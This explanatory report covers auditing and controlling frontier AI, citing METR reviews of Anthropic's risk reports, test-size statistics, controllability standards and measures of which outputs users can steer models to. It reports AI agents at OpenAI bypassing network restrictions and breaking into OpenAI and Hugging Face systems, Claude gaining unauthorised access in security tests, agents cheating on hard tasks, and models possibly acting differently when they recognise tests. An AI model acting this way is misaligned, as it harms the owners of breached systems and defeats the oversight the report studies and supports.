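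AAL-2 looks achievable for at least one developer by December 2026, some months later than forecast. Employee-like access goes beyond AAL-2 in some respects, but AAL-3 also requires several accredited auditors, monitoring over years, authority to examine anything, and funding from someone other than the audited company. It seems unlikely that all of these will be in place by early 2027. With six visitors using laptops, Anthropic is even further from AAL-4, which requires hardware checks and several independent teams.

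### Agreeing with the answer and rejecting the evidence

METR's October review of another part of the same August report illustrates what a limited assessment can and cannot settle. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in the previous report. Misalignment occurs when a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend.

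The argument for low risk rests on eight claims. The most important are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably contain most lesser problems. But if a model did have hidden, pervasive misalignment, Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the models being too weak to do much harm in secret, or on their not being misaligned.

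Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, under terms that predated the employee-level access, and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

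Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

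The reason for a low rating affects how long the rating lasts. If safeguards keep the risk down, the rating may still hold for the next release, as long as the safeguards work on the new model too. If the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, the rating stops holding when a stronger model is released. Anthropic and METR can therefore agree that the risk is "low" for July 2026 and still have quite different expectations for 2027.

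In May, METR (2026) had reached a similarly divided verdict on Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up AI research before it could fully automate it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

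A regulator could ask auditors to judge separately whether the risk is below the threshold and whether the developer's evidence shows that it is. In both of these reviews, METR answered yes to the first question and no to the second, so Anthropic would have failed under a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer.

### When the company chooses the evidence

An investigation at OpenAI shows how a conclusion can change with the data a company hands over. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems. The agents also broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

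Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then investigated, and *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises their findings. The researchers reviewed 1.2 million cache entries and about 1,300 very long transcripts, and estimated that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. The researchers also used AI agents to analyse the material, which repeatedly omitted evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence.

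Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a related problem, an incomplete search of the company's own records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the search found nothing else as serious.

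An outsider's request exposed the gap before the outsider had read the missing files. Auditors can build on this benefit of outside scrutiny by first asking for a full inventory of records and choosing their sample from it, because if they read only what the company selected, they can't tell a clean record from an incomplete one.

### What a clean test is worth

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that an auditor runs *n* independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance to 5 percent:

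(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is close to

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, an auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but cannot support a stronger claim. A system that failed once in 1,000 trials on average would still pass the test one time in 20, and with a million requests a day, it would fail about 1,000 times daily. The 38 tasks that METR gave Mythos 5 tested ability, not safety, but a safety test of that size with no failures would rule out only failure rates above about 8 percent.

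The bound tightens only in proportion to the number of trials, so supporting "below 1 in 100,000" takes 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure loosens the bound to about 4.7/n, so one failure in 3,000 trials supports only "below about 1 in 630". If the developer corrects that failure, reruns the same 3,000 trials and reports no failures, the formula no longer applies. The developer has fitted the system to the test, so the auditor needs new trials.

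The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Running 30 prompts 100 times each produces 3,000 results, but if the system always succeeds or always fails on a given prompt, the auditor has tested only 30 independent cases. The bound is then about 10 percent, rather than the 0.1 percent that 3,000 independent trials would give.

The bound also assumes that the auditor notices every failure. If a checker catches only a share *s* of them, the bound becomes 3/(sn). In METR's pilot, monitors caught more than 80 percent of bad behaviour in artificial scenarios. At a catch rate of 80 percent, 3,000 trials with no detected failures would support a failure rate below about 1 in 800, and the catch rate in real use could well be lower. Passes also need checking, since METR found that 16 percent of the agents' successes on its hard tasks involved cheating.

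The hardest assumption to defend is that the test resembles real use. A bound measured on ordinary requests is weak evidence about attackers, who keep trying until they find an input that works. The bound also fails if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. METR's (2026) main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage was that such recognition might have weakened the alignment test results. Running more trials of the same kind does not help with either problem.

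An auditor who reports a clean test should therefore state the number of trials, how many were truly different, how failures were detected, and which conditions the trials covered. This method doesn't work for catastrophes, because nobody can run 300,000 trials of a model escaping human control. The auditor instead has to test the steps that would lead to an escape, such as evading a monitor or copying weights, and use the results to argue about the risk of the escape itself.

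### Who pays the auditor

Companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, which gives those firms a conflict of interest. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, while approving accounts that hid large debts. Enron collapsed the following year. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms.

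Companies still pay their own auditors, and inspectors continue to find poor work. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board estimated that in 46 percent of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board selects riskier audits for inspection, so the share among all audits is probably lower, and the figure doesn't show that being paid by the client caused the failures.

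Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide better evidence on that point. In an experiment by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors, while others were randomly assigned one. A central fund paid the assigned auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors spot-checked their readings. The assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories cut emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone contributed. But a government could copy all of these changes for AI by charging developers a levy and assigning the auditors itself.

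METR's position at Anthropic is different because money isn't the main tie. It tested Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic's stated criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company. However, METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers "No", arguing that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has.

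The "No" seems too strong, because METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate more than once. The point about revocable authority is harder to dismiss. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the same limit, writing that evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop".

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes stricter independence rules at higher assurance levels. At AAL-2, auditors would need income from several sources, and at AAL-3 the audited company could not pay them at all. The paper also proposes a body like the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. Three of its authors work at METR and others at organisations that assess or insure AI, so some could gain from a larger market for audits. That doesn't make the proposals wrong,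 but it is a reason for someone outside the industry to set the standards.

The shortage of auditors may be a bigger obstacle than the fees. Random assignment does little if only two or three organisations can do the work, and a regulator will hesitate to withdraw accreditation from one of them. Until there are more auditors, a rule for companies that refuse access would help. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the auditor draw an adverse inference when a company denies access without a good reason, much as financial auditors withhold a clean opinion when they cannot get enough evidence. The regulator could also treat an unexplained refusal as a failure to meet a deployment condition.

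## Taking control of a running system: control points, handover and cost

An auditor can find out that an agent is misbehaving, but somebody else has to stop it. A technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024), provides a vocabulary for describing whether anyone can stop a system.

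TS 8200 defines controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in a system's functioning. A controller is an authorised person or another external agent, so a monitoring program with permission to cut off an AI agent counts as a controller. The system must show its state to the controller, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change that state. An AI agent that a company can watch on a dashboard but cannot interrupt meets only the first requirement.

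### States, control points and handover

A state is a stage of operation, such as "waiting for approval" or "paying". TS 8200 recommends that designers choose states that matter to the work, that last long enough to test, that qualified staff can observe, and that known operations can bring about.

A state is safe if it neither involves nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any whose safety is uncertain. A system that fails at its task may still be in a safe state, as when loan software overestimates the risk of a good loan and blocks it. The most serious unsafe state is an "out of control state", in which the system cannot receive or carry out instructions, perhaps because a connection has dropped.

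This scheme suits a machine whose states can all be listed, such as a lift, better than it suits a language model. TS 8200 acknowledges that nobody can determine all of a deep-learning model's outputs in advance, so unidentified states can always exist. Designers can still list the states of the software around the model, such as which tools are switched on, and control over that software is probably easier to demonstrate than control over the model itself.

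A control point is a part of the interface where a controller can apply a control. For an agent that makes payments, the control points might include a pause command, a spending limit and the credential it uses at the bank. The span of control is the subset of these points that serves a given purpose. An employee dealing with one supplier's complaint needs to be able to pause payments to that supplier, but doesn't need to be able to shut down the agent.

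An intervention then runs roughly as follows.

1. The controller observes the system's state by requesting data, receiving signals or watching what the system does.
2. The controller takes over a set of control points, which TS 8200 calls engagement. The system may confirm the takeover.
3. The controller issues an instruction, and the system starts moving to the target state. It may need time to adjust on the way.
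4. The controller checks that the system has arrived. If the change fails, the system can return to its original state and try again.
5. The controller releases the control points, which is called disengagement.

In a transfer of control, one controller disengages and another engages. The transfer doesn't change the system's behaviour by itself, and both sides can be uncertain while it happens. The agent may be halfway through a task, and the person taking over may not know what it has already done.

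Monkhouse's thesis on automated driving distinguishes traded control, where human and machine take turns, from shared control, where both act at once. Cruise control is traded because the driver switches it on and overrides it, while lane-keeping assistance is shared because the driver and the car both steer. The steps in TS 8200 describe traded control well, but they fit shared control less well, such as when a programmer and a coding agent edit the same files at the same time.

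### Which parts yield a number

The definitions in TS 8200 set no thresholds, but several suggest quantities an assessor could measure. For the rest, the assessor can only record a yes or no, or make a judgement.

| Element | Possible measurement | Checklist or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| State observation | Delay before a change of state reaches the controller; share of changes that reach the controller at all | Whether the designers defined the states that matter |
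| Safe and unsafe states | Share of test interventions that end in a safe state | Whether the list of states is complete |
| Stability of a state | Drift in chosen parameters over a set period | How much drift is tolerable |
| Control points and span | Share of the agent's types of action that a working control can block | Whether each controller has the right span |
| Engagement, disengagement and transfer | Time taken; share of attempts that succeed | Whether a procedure names who takes over |
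| Cost of control | Time, energy and money spent on each intervention | Which side effects are acceptable |

TS 8200 also has clauses on estimating costs and on controllability levels, but the free sample gives only their headings. ISO/IEC charges 159 Swiss francs for the full 34-page document. Anyone who reads that a product has reached some "controllability level" would have to buy it to learn what the level means.

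The same is true of the detailed procedures for verification and validation. In engineering, verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether it serves its purpose in use. For a pause command, a functional test would check whether the agent pauses, and a non-functional test would measure how long it takes to pause when the system is busy. TS 8200 provides for both kinds of test and includes example forms for the results. A completed form records only that someone ran a test, so the regulator also needs the measured times.

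### What share of drivers could cope

ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles, rates each hazard by severity, exposure (how often the dangerous driving situation arises) and controllability (how well the people involved could avoid harm by reacting in time). The measure of controllability includes a percentage.

| Class | Description | Share of drivers or other road users who can usually avoid harm |
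|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No figure needed |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Under 90% |

Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the C2 figure from the 2011 edition. The 99 percent for C1 fits the standard's rule that neighbouring classes differ by a factor of ten, since the share of drivers who fail drops from 10 percent for C2 to 1 percent for C1. The article also points out that the wording doesn't specify which drivers to count, and that "usually" could mean more than half the time or more than nine times in ten.

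The three ratings together determine how strict the safety requirements must be. The grades run from A to D, with D the strictest, and hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, reproduces the table that carmakers use, which is equivalent to adding the class numbers for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3). A total of 7 gives grade A, and each further point raises the grade by one letter. Adding ratings is usually a mistake, but it is easier to defend here because the exposure and controllability classes, unlike those for severity, rise in roughly tenfold steps, so adding their numbers resembles multiplying probabilities.

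NHTSA applied the method to a system that keeps a car centred in its lane. For a car whose driver is supposed to supervise, it graded the sudden loss of the system B if the driver was paying attention and D if not, although the system and the fault were the same. NHTSA cites one study in which distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after an alert, and others in which drivers took around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. At 100 km/h, a car covers 19 metres in 0.7 seconds and 278 metres in 10 seconds.

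A European industry code from 2009 accepts a hazard as C2 if 20 ordinary drivers all cope with it in a trial. By the formula for clean tests in the previous section, that result supports a success rate of only at least about 86 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Supporting a rate of 90 percent takes 29 drivers without a failure, and 99 percent takes 299.

A cheaper method is expert judgement. *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving* describes how trained raters can score a driver's handling of a takeover. AI models have not yet proved good substitutes for such experts. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models real hazard cases from carmakers' safety work, all involving a car that accelerates or pulls when it shouldn't. Two engineers had reviewed each case and agreed on about 90 percent of the ratings and other annotations.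 On controllability, the best model scored 0.216 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each class equal weight. The models assigned 15 percent of the hazards that needed a grade of A or higher to ordinary quality management, and this rose to 41 percent when they wrote out their reasoning first. Newer models may do better, but an expert currently needs to check any controllability rating written by AI.

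### When there is no driver

A driverless car has nobody whose reactions can be tested, so NHTSA assigned such cars C3 throughout. The 41 safety specialists at Monkhouse's 2017 workshop concluded that the concept of controllability could not be applied to automated driving unchanged.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring "transferability" instead, meaning the car's ability to hand over from its main driving software to a backup and reach a safe state before a fault causes harm. The time available for this is called the fault-tolerant time interval. A tester injects faults, records how long the car takes to detect each one, start the backup and reach a safe state, and counts how often it finishes in time. The car's class depends on the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate, so that small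 samples aren't rewarded.

The proposal also compares the class a backup was designed for with the class that tests support in a given setting. A car designed to pull onto the hard shoulder cannot do so if the shoulder is blocked. Similarly, a shutdown command that works on an AI agent in the developer's laboratory may fail at a customer's site where the agent has left other programs running. A regulator should therefore ask for results from tests run under actual conditions of use.

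### Control, oversight and Article 14

Laws on AI more often refer to "oversight" than to control. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) defines control as operational measures, taken before or while a system acts, to prevent failures. Oversight means either reviewing what has already happened or working through policy and management. For example, a cap on an agent's payments is control, while a monthly review of those payments is oversight. An alarm is also oversight, but it prevents harm only if someone can use a control when it sounds.

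The boundary between a system and its oversight depends partly on how a company diagrams the system. An inspector at the end of an automated production line can be drawn as part of the system or as an overseer outside it. Manheim and Homewood accept either description, as long as the company documents what the inspector is meant to achieve and how.

Some machines, such as fuel injectors, act too fast for a person to supervise. Engineers program the injectors' limits in advance, which works because they know every situation in which the limits must hold. Nobody can list those situations for a general-purpose agent, so a person often has to handle the ones that preset limits don't cover. Manheim and Homewood warn that this person may be there only to satisfy a formal requirement.

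Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, spot anomalies, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on it, and interpret its output correctly. The overseer must also be able to ignore or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Two people must normally confirm a match from remote biometric identification separately before anyone acts on it. Like the Act's logging duties, Article 14 does not apply yet.

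*Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Technical Standardisation* (2024) divides human oversight into understanding, monitoring and intervention. TS 8200 mainly concerns monitoring and intervention, and describes controllability as a technical prerequisite for oversight. ISO 26262 instead tests whether people succeed. Article 14 covers all three parts of oversight but sets no success rate or time limit, so its force depends on what "effectively" means. Manheim and Homewood object that the Act assumes without evidence that oversight works and leaves standards bodies to define it.

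Those bodies could borrow the car industry's approach and require that a certain share of trained overseers catch and correct a planted error before it does harm. The result would depend on every step. Suppose that overseers notice 80 percent of planted errors and choose the right response to 90 percent of those, and that the control then works in time in 95 percent of cases. Although each step usually succeeds, together they would prevent only 68 percent of the harm (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95), which would put the system in C3.

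### Whether people notice

The 80 percent in that example may be optimistic. *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems* (Becker, Brewer and colleagues) cites several studies showing that people find it inherently difficult to stay engaged when their only task is to watch.

Experiments on "silent" failures, in which the automation stops working properly without a warning, measure the effect. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* put drivers through 28 failure conditions. Drivers took over later when the failure was mild, and a second, listening task delayed them further and made their first steering corrections smaller. The researchers estimated that in at least about 1 failure in 100, the driver would leave the road before taking over. If real drivers do no better, these failures are at the lower edge of C1 at best.

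*Under pressure* reports a simulator experiment with more than 30 drivers. Six took manual control after the car's turn signals failed silently, and nine did after a failure that was made explicit to them. The difference was not statistically significant, and most drivers did not take over in either case. That wasn't necessarily a mistake, because a broken turn signal may not justify taking over. The experiment measured how often drivers intervened, and drivers may notice a problem much more often than they intervene.

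Both experiments involve a visible road and a physical task, whereas someone supervising a software agent usually reads text. The closest evidence for that kind of supervision is Dai and colleagues' test, in which panels of people missed most of the alterations in falsified agent logs. Those readers had time to study each log. A supervisor watching dozens of live agents has less, so a regulator should ask for catch rates at the workload the deployer plans.

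### A hypothetical payment agent

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers, making 40 payments a minute that average $500. It then starts sending every payment to a fraudster. A monitor takes 90 seconds to raise the alarm, a manager takes 60 seconds to decide, and revoking the agent's bank credential takes 30 seconds.

Intervention time = 90 + 60 + 30 = 180 seconds

Payments made = 40 per minute × 3 minutes = 120

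Money sent = 120 × $500 = $60,000

The stop worked as designed, and a checklist would record a pass. Breaking the time into parts shows what the company could change.

| Change | Intervention time | Payments | Money sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 seconds | 120 | $60,000 |
| The monitor detects the fault in half the time | 135 seconds | 90 | $45,000 |
| The monitor revokes the credential itself and a manager reviews it afterwards | 120 seconds | 80 | $40,000 |
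| A limit of 10 payments a minute | 180 seconds | 30 | $15,000 |

The limit saves the most without making anyone faster, though the agent also does its legitimate work at a quarter of the speed.

Now suppose that the bank holds each payment for *h* seconds, during which the company can cancel it. A payment made *s* seconds after the fault begins becomes final at *s* + *h*. If the company stops the agent and cancels all held payments at time *T*, it loses only the payments that were final by then:

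s + h < T, which means s < T − h

With a hold of 120 seconds and a total intervention time of 180, the company loses the payments from the first 60 seconds, which is 40 payments or $20,000. With a hold of four minutes, it loses nothing. The company avoids all irreversible loss only when

detection time + decision time + time to carry out the stop < time to irreversible harm

Shinde and colleagues' condition for cars has the same form, with the fault-tolerant time interval on the right-hand side. Time is measured from the first wrongful payment, not from the alarm. The stop must also cancel any held payments, because revoking the credential alone would let them go through.

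This rule shouldn't use an average intervention time, because some interventions take much longer. If the manager is asleep and takes 20 minutes to decide, the intervention lasts 22 minutes, and the agent makes 880 payments worth $440,000. A regulator could require unannounced drills, including some at night, and apply the rule to the slowest results. The numbers for test drivers also apply here, so 29 successful drills in a row would support a success rate of 90 percent.

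For some actions, the time to irreversible harm is practically zero. If an agent emails a customer database to a stranger or deletes files that have no backup, the damage is done before any monitor can react. Only a control that applies before the action, such as a required approval or a withheld permission, is adequate. Deciding which actions need such a control also depends on the agent's reachable set, meaning everything that permitted inputs could make it do.

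### The cost of stopping

Stopping the agent also stops its legitimate payments. It normally makes 19,200 of them in an eight-hour day, worth $9.6 million. Suppliers who aren't paid may charge late fees or hold back deliveries. TS 8200 counts these external effects as part of the cost of control, along with the time and other resources spent.

This cost affects how soon anyone will act. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is genuine, *L* the loss that a stop would prevent, and *C* the cost of the stop. Stopping pays on average when

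pL > C

If it takes ten minutes to investigate an alarm, a genuine fraud would cost another $200,000 in that time. A ten-minute pause that costs $5,000 is justified if the alarm has more than a 2.5 percent chance of being genuine. If the only available control shuts down the whole finance system for a day at a cost of $150,000, the manager needs to be 75 percent sure. Gathering that much evidence adds to the intervention time. Adding a cheap, narrow control can therefore improve safety more than speeding up the full shutdown. The manager's authority to use either control is a matter of accountability.

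Shinde and colleagues describe three kinds of fallback for cars that also suit other systems people depend on. A fail-safe system stops. A fail-degraded system continues under restrictions, so the payment agent might pay only small amounts to long-standing suppliers. A fail-operational system switches to a backup that does the full job. This last option disrupts customers least, but a backup that runs on the same AI model may have the same fault.

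Stopping a system can leave it in an unsafe state. A car that halts in a traffic lane can cause a collision, and an agent interrupted between debiting one account and crediting another leaves money missing. Software engineers prevent the second problem by making the two steps a single "atomic" operation, which happens completely or not at all. TS 8200 defines the term but warns that some side effects cannot be reversed.

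Many continuity plans assume that people will take over from the agent. If a clerk can check and send one payment a minute, replacing this agent takes 40 clerks, and a company that has automated the work is unlikely to have kept them. The company can test its plan by switching the agent off for an hour on a quiet day. If managers refuse because the business could not cope without it, they will probably hesitate to switch it off in an emergency too.

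## Measuring which outputs a user can steer a model to

Control also includes steering. A company that can pause a chatbot within a second may still be unable to make it answer in one short sentence. Control engineers developed a mathematical theory of steering for machines such as aircraft and power grids. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) applied it to models that generate text and images. They asked which outputs a user can get from a model at all, before asking which prompt works best.

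### A conversation as a control system

Suppose a user wants a string of exactly seven characters. Control theory describes the conversation as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ | Starting state: the conversation before the user tries to steer it | "Hello!" |
| uₜ | Control input at turn t | A request for seven characters, or "too long, try again" |
| φ | The model, which turns the conversation so far into a reply | A chatbot |
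| xₜ | State after turn t: the latest reply | "Good day" |
| h | Readout: a rule for measuring the reply | Count the characters |
| yₜ = h(xₜ) | Measured output | 8 |

Nobody has to know how φ works, so black-box access is enough.

The reachable set contains every measured output that some sequence of permitted inputs can produce from a given starting prompt in t turns. If U is the collection of permitted inputs, then

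R(x₀, U, t) = {y : some u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ in U give yₜ = y}

Suppose that after "Hello!" the user can get the model to produce only strings of 2, 3, 5 or 8 characters. The reachable set is then {2, 3, 5, 8}. After "Hey", it might be {3, 5, 9}.

The controllable set contains the outputs that a user can reach from every starting prompt. For these two openings, it is {3, 5}. In general, it is the intersection of the reachable sets:

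C(t) = ⋂ R(x₀, U, t), over all starting prompts x₀

Calibration is how closely the output follows the request. A model that returned a random length from 1 to 10 characters, whatever the user requested, would eventually produce every length, so all ten would count as controllable. But it would be useless to someone who needed seven characters. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report the correlation between requested and measured values, and the average gap between them. The random model would meet a deployment condition that required only a large controllable set.

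A scoring program rates each text's formality from 0 (casual) to 1 (formal). Because formality varies continuously, the researchers divide this range into ten bins, each 0.1 wide, and accept a result within 0.1 of the target.

### How many samples it takes

Nobody can try every prompt, so the method sends random inputs and records which bins the outputs fall into. The number of samples, m, must satisfy

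m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

N is the number of bins. The threshold p is the smallest probability worth detecting, and the method ignores any bin that the random inputs hit less often than that. δ is the accepted chance of missing at least one of the other bins, so δ = 0.05 means 95 percent confidence of finding them all.

One sample misses a given bin with probability at most 1 − p, so m independent samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N bins, the chance of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the formula. The separate condition that m be at least N is needed because m samples can't fill more than m bins. With a single bin, this is the calculation behind the 3/n bound for clean tests.

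For ten string lengths, with p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05:

log(0.05/10) / log(0.95) = (−5.298) / (−0.0513) ≈ 103.3

The auditor therefore needs 104 samples. Cheng and colleagues tested this number on formality with Gemma3-4B, a small Google model. They generated 10,000 texts to find which bins the model reached at least 5 percent of the time, then ran the 104-sample estimate 200 times. The estimate met the guaranteed 95 percent confidence level, and about 40 samples would have been enough.

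The formula needs no assumptions about the model, and adding bins requires few extra samples. A hundred bins need only 149 samples. Lowering p increases the number far more, and one of the paper's examples gives too small a number. The example tests whether prompts can steer a model's toxicity score through a target range, with N = 8, p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05. It recommends 2,204 samples, but the theorem requires 5,073. The smaller figure matches the result of using a base-10 logarithm in one place and a natural logarithm in the other. An auditor who used it would be guaranteed only about 12 percent confidence, not 95 percent.

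### Rare outputs

With 104 samples, an output that occurs 1 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of never appearing. Some harmful outputs are much rarer than that. If p is one in a million and there are still ten bins,

m ≥ 5.298 / 0.000001 ≈ 5.3 million

A service that handles a million requests a day would produce such an output about once a day. For complicated attributes, Cheng and colleagues suggest using just two bins, "safe" and "unsafe", but that only reduces the requirement to 3.7 million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling computationally infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Plain sampling is difficult because an event of probability μ turns up about once in every 1/μ ordinary runs (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026).

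Rare harmful outputs occur often enough to matter in practice. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models without jailbreaks. They first took one answer to each request, with the model choosing the most likely word at every step, and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: one try | Requests with at least one: 10,000 tries |
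|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

They also found that importance sampling can estimate the probabilities with fewer samples. The tester alters the model's internal activations to make it less safe, samples from the altered version, and corrects for the alteration. Suppose the altered model writes a certain harmful answer with probability 0.2 and the original writes it with probability 0.0001. Each time the answer appears, the tester counts it as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of a harmful answer. On average this gives the right probability for the original model, and the tester sees the answer in about one in five samples instead of one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples.

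This method needs white-box access, so an auditor limited to prompts cannot use it. The altered model must also be able to produce every harmful answer the original could give. Each estimate applies to only one exact wording of a request. Innocent rewording changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an auditor has to sample wordings as well as answers.

### From one starting prompt to many

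To estimate the controllable set, Cheng and colleagues estimate the reachable set from each of k starting prompts and keep only the bins that appear in all of them. Since one odd opening could eliminate almost everything, their definition includes a tolerance, α. A bin belongs to the α-controllable set if at least a share 1 − α of starting prompts can reach it. The number of starting prompts must satisfy

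k ≥ log(ε δ_C) / log(1 − α)

ε limits how much the estimate may wrongly include, and δ_C is the accepted chance of exceeding that limit. The researchers used α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, with 95 percent confidence overall. If δ_C is half of the remaining 5 percent, ten bins require 64 starting prompts with 198 conversations each, for a total of 12,672. Each prompt needs 198 conversations instead of 104 because all 64 estimates have to be right together. For outputs as rare as one in a million, the total would be about 650 million conversations.

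The estimate is stricter than the definition. Suppose 95 percent of starting prompts can reach a certain length and the rest never can. With α = 0.1, the length belongs in the set, but the estimate includes it only if all 64 sampled prompts reach it, which has a probability of 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4 percent. Cheng and colleagues state that their estimate never leaves out a bin that belongs, but this is true only when α is zero. Their results may therefore understate what users can get from the models.

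### What the models could reach

The main text experiments used three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. Another model, Mistral-7B, wrote the opening lines. A program then requested a random target, measured the reply and, if it was wrong, told the model both the target and the measured result. Each exchange lasted up to five turns. The table shows the share of targets in the estimated controllable set after five turns, when the first request included five worked examples.

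| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | Below 100% | 100% | 100% |
| String of 1 to 10 characters | Below 80% | Below 80% | 80% |
| Average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Odd or even number | Below 100% | 100% | Below 100% |

A model's success on one task did not reliably predict its success on another. Qwen3-4B covered the whole range of formality but only 7 percent of word lengths, where it tended to repeat stock sentences about a cat on a mat or a quick brown fox. SmolLM3-3B usually gave an odd or even number as requested, but it failed the controllability test on that task because its success depended on how the conversation had begun, which an average accuracy score would have hidden.

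Feedback sometimes brought Qwen3-4B closer to the requested formality. When the target was 25.65 percent, its first text, a complaint about the weather, scored 12.27. After one correction, it wrote a complaint about the rain that scored 25.24. When the target was 96.31 percent, it kept producing stiff orders to proceed to "the designated location", which all scored above 99.6 despite repeated corrections. These texts still count as reaching the target because the method accepts anything within 10 points. A user who needs more precision would have to choose a smaller tolerance, which requires more bins.

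Larger Qwen models, up to 14 billion parameters, did better. But without worked examples, even the largest missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

Image models show why calibration should be measured separately. FLUX-s and SDXL could produce every level of colour saturation, but the correlation between the requested and produced levels was under 0.1. FLUX-s did better with object counts. When asked for a specific number of objects from 0 to 20, it was typically off by 3.5, and the correlation between the requested and produced numbers was above 0.9.

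### The choice of inputs

*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) places this method in a wider theory. It treats a generative model as four nested systems that change over time. From innermost to outermost, information moves between words, through the model's layers, from each new word to the next, and between the model and the outside world. A controller can act on each system. Steering by prompt belongs to the outermost one, where the controller sees only what the model does and can't adjust its internal state.

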